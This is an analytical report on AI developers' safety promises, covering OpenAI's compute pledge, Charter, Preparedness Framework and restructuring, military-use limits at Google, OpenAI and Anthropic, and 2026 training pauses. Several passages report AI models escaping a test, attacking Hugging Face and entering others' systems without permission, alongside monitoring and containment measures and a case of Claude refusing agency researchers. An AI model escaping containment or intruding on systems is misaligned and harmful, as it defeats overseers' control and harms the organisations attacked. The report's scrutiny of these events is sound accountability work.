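OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It has promised to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research, to help a careful rival if one is about to overtake it, to hold back dangerous models under a safety framework, and to keep a nonprofit in charge of the business. The computing pledge looked the easiest to measure, but the researchers it was meant for reportedly never got close to the promised amount. Nonprofit control survived in a reduced form, largely because two state attorneys general had the legal power to challenge OpenAI's plan to end it.

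### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who ran the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

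Compute means access to the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by that day, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI did not explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. It also expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work outside Superalignment towards the total.

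*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported ten months later that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing six unnamed people familiar with its work. One of them said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

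These readings differ widely. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 1,000 units a year. After ten months, OpenAI would have owed about 167 units on the first reading, 42 on the second, and as few as 8 on the third. Since the four years do not end until July 2027, the company could also have said it would make up any shortfall later.

The team got its chips from a budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between resets. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some work, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

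The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board, including Sutskever, fired chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned that month after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

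Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They did not mention the 20% in the passages Kahn quotes, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

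The anonymous former colleagues may have had grievances, but some also feared losing their jobs or their shares, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticized it. (Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company had never enforced it.) Leike publicly confirmed the shortage, though not its size. OpenAI therefore probably failed to deliver what most readers of the announcement would have expected, but its vague schedule makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI could still have honoured the pledge through other researchers after dissolving the team, but outsiders would have needed the company's figures to know.

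### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

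*Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as one way OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Following it would be a large sacrifice, since OpenAI would stop competing just as AGI came within reach. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed.

OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, and it might not have to even when AGI is near. If OpenAI thought that it and a careful rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the rival would meet the typical trigger. But the rival would not clearly be getting there "before we do", so OpenAI could carry on. The clause mainly covers a rival that is clearly ahead. Like Anthropic's surviving promise to delay, it would therefore not stop a close race that includes a careless competitor.

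*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five new principles but left out the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker, because OpenAI could work with a rival on safety while still competing with it. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

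That conclusion may go too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. OpenAI had also promised California that it would publish the Charter, in an agreement the state's attorney general signed when the company restructured in October 2025. That agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), describes the Charter as the principles that OpenAI's new business company "will use to execute the Mission". An official in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, called the Charter one of the main concessions the state had obtained, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, welcomed the concession but said that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's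 certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

OpenAI now has two sets of principles and has not made clear how they fit together. In June 2026, it introduced its public policy agenda by listing Altman's new principles as the five core principles that guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his post does not mention the Charter. The clause remains in the Charter, but it seems to be lapsing, because OpenAI now explains its decisions using principles that leave it out.

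### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In that version, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It then rated each model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

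In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four levels with two, High and Critical. OpenAI could now sell a model at the High level once it judged that the model's safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, saying it would address the problem through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. And it dropped the promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments, the change that Zhu found missing from the company's list of revisions.

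The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches High if it can, for example, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target without human help. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a stricter standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and as of April 2025 it had not written it.

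The competitor clause was the most important addition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer produces a model with High or Critical abilities and does not protect it comparably. Its reasoning was much like Anthropic's in 2024, but it attached four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
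- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, because if OpenAI lowers its safeguards on these grounds without an announcement, it will have broken its own rule, and an employee or a leaked document could reveal the breach. OpenAI is not known to have made such an announcement. It told readers about the clause when it published the new version, which Anthropic had not done with its own clause.

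The other conditions offer less protection. OpenAI would find it hard to confirm how well a secretive rival protects its models. The second condition becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more dangerous, because OpenAI's own contribution to the overall risk looks smaller. And the requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a low minimum if the rival is very careless. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and a rival released a comparable model with a score of 30, this last condition would allow OpenAI to drop from 80 to 31, unless OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk was too high.

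### The framework after the summer of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The previous month, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. It said the new measures were part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the attack.

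OpenAI's conduct that summer eased some of the suspicion that a company invites when it rewrites its rules just as they start to matter. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra in August until the work met stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies the existing threshold for hacking, so the company did not change the threshold to keep Astra below it.

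However, OpenAI made that decision about its own model, using its own tests and a standard it could amend. Outsiders will need to check whether the rewritten framework keeps the halt at the Critical level and the four conditions on lowering safeguards. A public description of current safeguards can't replace those rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them in use, but OpenAI could change those practices without breaking a promise.

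OpenAI has also proposed shared standards as a way to deal with careless competitors. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for every developer to have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing certain levels of capability. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argued that such standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They said OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules, and that its pause in September had hurt its competitive position. The competitor clause lets OpenAI move closer to a less careful rival's standards, whereas shared standards would require the rival to become more careful. Until shared standards exist, OpenAI has a reason to keep the clause.

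### Nonprofit control and capped returns

OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

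The nonprofit's control had already proved weaker than it looked. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, but he was back within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, it could not override the employees on whom the company depended.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and to leave the nonprofit with charitable work. It argued that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the amount of money it now needed. Opponents objected that a charity would give up control of its most valuable asset. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring that October.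 The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit's power** | Controls management of the business | None beyond that of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
| **Mission comes before profit** | Always | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
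| **Control of AGI** | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| **Investors' returns** | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Not capped |
| **Nonprofit's stake** | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general could influence the outcome because they supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit holds charitable assets in California, and the state could have challenged a restructuring that misused them, but it agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions to the two states and judges the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

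The strongest concession concerns safety decisions. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and even stop a release. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, it can do so even if a model is within the Preparedness Framework's limits for release. The committee's chair, who was Zico Kolter when the restructuring took effect, may not sit on the business company's board. On safety and security matters, that company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's powers, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

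These powers depend on directors who are willing to use them. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to oversee. The agreement required only that, within a year, a second director not sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain adds that a document OpenAI has not published defines some of the committee's powers. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The largest of them, Microsoft, owns 27%, according to Fortune (2026).

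The change in the nonprofit's finances is harder to judge. If OpenAI becomes merely very successful, a charity with 26% of it will do much better than one with 2%. If AGI produces profits far above the old caps, the public could lose a great deal, because the nonprofit would have received everything above them. The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the people responsible for safety a reason to prefer speed.

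OpenAI's special arrangements for AGI have also ended. Its deal with Microsoft used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have kept the technology off the market. Not For Private Gain reports that the restructuring ended that possibility. Willison (2026) traced how OpenAI had described the arrangement since 2019 and found that a clause cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his new principles.

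Fortune found that OpenAI's nonprofit had also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI replied that the wording had changed "to serve the same goal", and it still refers to safety elsewhere. The wording matters more than at an ordinary company because the directors must judge safety decisions by the mission alone. However, the agreement with California defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation rather than its tax filings.

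### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general who had made the agreement with OpenAI, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants include both the business and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

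No court has yet tested these allegations. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major developer had found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes his reply and Bonta's claim that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive.

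Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could also have used against a company that had signed no agreement with him. The agreement gave his office regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and executives, but he still needed a subpoena in September to investigate. The subpoena may be ordinary legal procedure, or it may mean that the state did not learn everything it wanted to know from the meetings.

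### How the four promises compare

Outside authority seems to have protected OpenAI's promises better than exact wording did. The computing pledge sounded firm because it included a number, but only OpenAI could see how many chips the team received, and the employees who knew risked their shares if they complained in public. The attorneys general had to apply vague terms such as "mission" and "control", but they could demand documents and go to court.

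How hard each promise was to keep also affected how long it lasted. Every quarter, OpenAI had to supply its safety researchers with chips that its product teams also wanted, and the safety team closed within a year. The Charter's clause has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up, which probably explains why it remained in the text for at least eight years. Even the attorneys general did not save the parts of the old structure that cost investors the most, such as the caps on their returns.

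OpenAI can find large amounts of computing power for safety when its own work depends on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to its computing costs. The figure is not comparable with the 2023 pledge, which concerned long-term research and a fixed amount of computing power. But OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced work until it met tougher security standards, so spending on safeguards helped it resume that work. The Superalignment team had no such leverage. If OpenAI had promised not to train larger models until the team received its share, managers would have had a reason to approve the team's requests.

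## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published limits on military use of their AI. OpenAI deleted its general ban on military use in 2024, and Google removed its ban on weapons work in 2025. Anthropic also dropped many of its restrictions, but in February 2026 it refused to drop the last two. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then excluded Anthropic's products from military contracts.

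### Google's ban on weapons work

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Most of its staff learned about the work early in 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software was for non-offensive purposes, but in June it told staff it would not renew the contract.

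Days later Pichai published AI principles that excluded four kinds of work. They included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

These words did not clearly rule out the contract that had caused the protest. Maven's software labelled objects in video, so Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was not to injure anyone, even if officers later used the labels to choose targets. The principles seem to have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.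 But it also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security.

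This is a reason to work with democratic armed forces, but it does not explain why Google also dropped its limit on surveillance, since a democracy can lead in AI and still respect international norms. The new principles mention international law and human rights as standards for Google's oversight of its work, but no longer list any excluded products. An engineer who objects to a weapons project can therefore no longer quote a rule against it, and would have to show that the project conflicts with international law or human rights.

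Staff opinion had led Google to make the promise but did not stop the company from dropping it. In 2024 Google showed that it was willing to confront protesters when it dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

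### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, the rules its customers accept, prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The second ban was easy to apply because it depended on the field of work rather than on how much harm the work might do. It was also so broad that, read literally, it covered an army's payroll software.

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use but kept a rule against using its service to harm people, including to "develop or use weapons". It presented the new policies as a more readable version of the old ones. After a journalist at The Intercept asked about the deletion, OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, and gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. That is a good argument for exempting cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole ban.

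OpenAI's later work came closer to combat. In December 2024 it agreed to help the weapons manufacturer Anduril improve systems that detect and destroy hostile drones. The companies described this work as defensive. An anti-drone system is still a weapon in the ordinary sense, even if, as OpenAI could argue, destroying a drone harms nobody. The agreement is therefore hard to reconcile with the rule against developing weapons, unless one reads the rule as covering only weapons aimed at people. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and said that all uses would have to comply with its policies.

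On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified work. Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published was weaker, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans.

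The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater." He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, but he had a point about the weapons clause, which mostly repeated existing rules. OpenAI answered such criticism by saying that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in Pentagon policy would not loosen the limit. It also said it would run its own safety systems and supply the models only through the cloud. If those controls work as described, they give OpenAI a way to notice and prevent misuse that Anthropic did not have.

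### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025 they also had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. In July 2025 Anthropic received its own agreement for up to $200 million over two years.

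That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to include a similar clause in every contract to buy AI. According to Judge Rita Lin's district court order, Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

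Anthropic opposed letting Claude control weapons by itself because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also set a limit on surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. A few analysts could study only a small part of them, but an AI system could use them to reconstruct the movements of millions of people.

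Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a security risk and essential to the military. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

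### The penalties

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud provider with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

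The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified it in a memo that called Anthropic a "hostile" party and an unacceptable threat. Yet on 4 March he wrote in an email to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military still used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Other agencies discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. This suggests that officials objected more to the company's conditions than to the safety of its software.

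### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the other. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation.

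The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

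The law in the Californian case concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority in Washington therefore did not require evidence that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malice. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

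The courts also interpreted the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. According to Lin's order, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The order also says that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in an operation, but that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

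The two rulings disagree most importantly about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to the rejected contract term. Neither ruling gives a company the right to keep the military as a customer while keeping its limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and the D.C. Circuit allowed it to treat the limits themselves as a security risk.

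Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force, so the Pentagon can require contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

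### How much Anthropic's limits protect

Critics of military AI point out how much Anthropic was willing to allow. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. The weapons limit allows Claude to help select targets if a person approves each strike, and a person who has seconds to check each recommendation may approve nearly all of them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has long argued that language models make too many errors for this kind of work, even with a person in charge.

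Claude may already have contributed to controversial operations. The Romanian newspaper article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul) cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Someone who considers that raid or the Iran war unlawful would count this lack of objection against the company.

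The weapons limit may also be temporary. Anthropic based it on Claude's present reliability, so it could lift the limit after building a more reliable model without contradicting its reasons. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and it cannot block a forbidden use. Anthropic refused to delete the limits, but we do not know whether the military always observed them.

### The case against limits set by suppliers

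The government's strongest argument is that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove the politicians who control the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive, and Congress can ban a use of AI that the public finds unacceptable. If each supplier adds its own bans, a company's moral views can restrict what a lawful government does, and another company's views might be worse than Anthropic's.

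Another argument, a practical one, is that commanders need to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to make that call while a missile was approaching. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". He wrote this for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and supported the government in the Washington case.

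These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they are much weaker grounds for punishing a company that offers its product on stated terms, particularly as Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The argument from democracy is also strongest where the law has kept up with the technology, and Anthropic says that surveillance law has not.

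Michael has since described the limits as broader than they were when the talks failed. He said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management software. Lin found that only the two restrictions remained in dispute, so Michael may have been referring to earlier terms.

### A customer that can also punish

A company that keeps a costly promise may lose sales to a competitor that does not. A government can impose that loss and also discourage the company's other customers, order all its agencies to stop using the company's products at once, or threaten to take what the company will not sell. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers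 contacted it with concerns.

This kind of pressure also affects companies that are not its target. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A developer considering a new limit on military use now has to weigh the risk of losing customers who have nothing to do with the military, as well as one contract.

The government's threats against an AI developer are more effective when a rival is willing to supply the military. If every capable developer refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have to accept the limits, build its own model, or force someone to cooperate. Once one developer agrees to terms the Pentagon accepts, the others lose business and the government may get the use they refused. Hegseth made this point when he told Amodei about his other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal soon confirmed it. But willing rivals also weaken the case for compulsion,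 since the Pentagon doesn't need to force one company to provide what it can buy from another.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google saw a common interest with Anthropic and personally filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case. Their employers could have strengthened Anthropic's position more by insisting on the same terms.

### Why Anthropic's limits held

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
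|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No military use | No mass surveillance of Americans, and no lethal autonomous warfare |
| **Where the company stated it** | Published principles | Usage policies for customers | Terms governing the Pentagon's use |
| **Result** | Removed in February 2025 | Deleted in January 2024 | Kept in 2026, at the cost of military contracts |

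OpenAI's ban was the easiest to apply but the first to be dropped, so exact wording does not explain why some limits lasted longer than others. The ban's breadth may even have hurt it, because a ban that also covers harmless work gives a company a good reason to rewrite it. The narrowness that critics dislike in Anthropic's limits probably helped them last, because they blocked only two uses and the company could still do most of the military work it wanted.

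The contract mattered because the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to new terms, whereas Google and OpenAI could change a web page whenever they liked. Anthropic had to give a named official a yes or no by a fixed time. But a contract alone can't have been enough to protect a restriction, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations.

Anthropic had publicly defended the two surviving limits. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so customers and employees would have noticed if he had given in a month later. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Reputation and leadership therefore seem to explain why limits last better than wording does, though with only three companies we cannot separate their effects.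 Amodei's leadership did not protect every promise, since Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause model development in February. Refusing two uses put far less of its business at risk than a pause would have.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It had many customers outside government, and Lin's injunction suspended the most damaging penalties within a month. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have gone bankrupt before a court ruled. Anthropic now also answers to public shareholders. The day after it listed in November, as its shares fell, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

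## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on safety grounds and held back models they could have sold. Many of these decisions followed incidents in which the companies' models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The decisions are the strongest recent evidence that AI companies restrain themselves, because they slowed the companies down in a close race and mostly went beyond what the companies had promised. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and outsiders could check little of what happened.

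| Date | Step | Did an earlier promise require it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public | Apparently not | Anthropic released a similar model in June |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and some work on Astra | Partly | OpenAI resumed in stages |
| About August | Anthropic pauses some training | Apparently not | Anthropic resumed after several weeks |
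| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Not explicitly | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Disputable | Planned for January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before new models help build others | No | No end date |

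### OpenAI's pauses

In its first pause, on 7 August, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the company's stricter security requirements. Altman said the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely, as Fiegerman reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

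Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, halting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

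OpenAI cited the Critical threshold, at which its framework requires a halt, when it explained the slowdown. But it had paused the work before it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, earlier than the framework required. The attack on Hugging Face might have led to a pause anyway, so it is hard to know how much the written promise contributed. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days of rating it Critical, which was consistent with the framework if the safeguards were good enough, a judgment OpenAI made itself.

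In mid-September Altman argued that older safety frameworks focused on releasing finished models and that companies now needed rules for developing them. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that before any major reinforcement learning run, OpenAI now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that the run would be safe.

OpenAI soon had to act on one of these arguments. After another incident that month, it said an assumption in its safety case had proved false. It stopped the training run and then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had to confirm it had fixed the fault and do more security testing before resuming. It also gave up training the model involved. The framework did not explicitly call for this pause,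 but the safety case helped in a way a vague promise could not have, because it included a specific condition that could turn out to be false.

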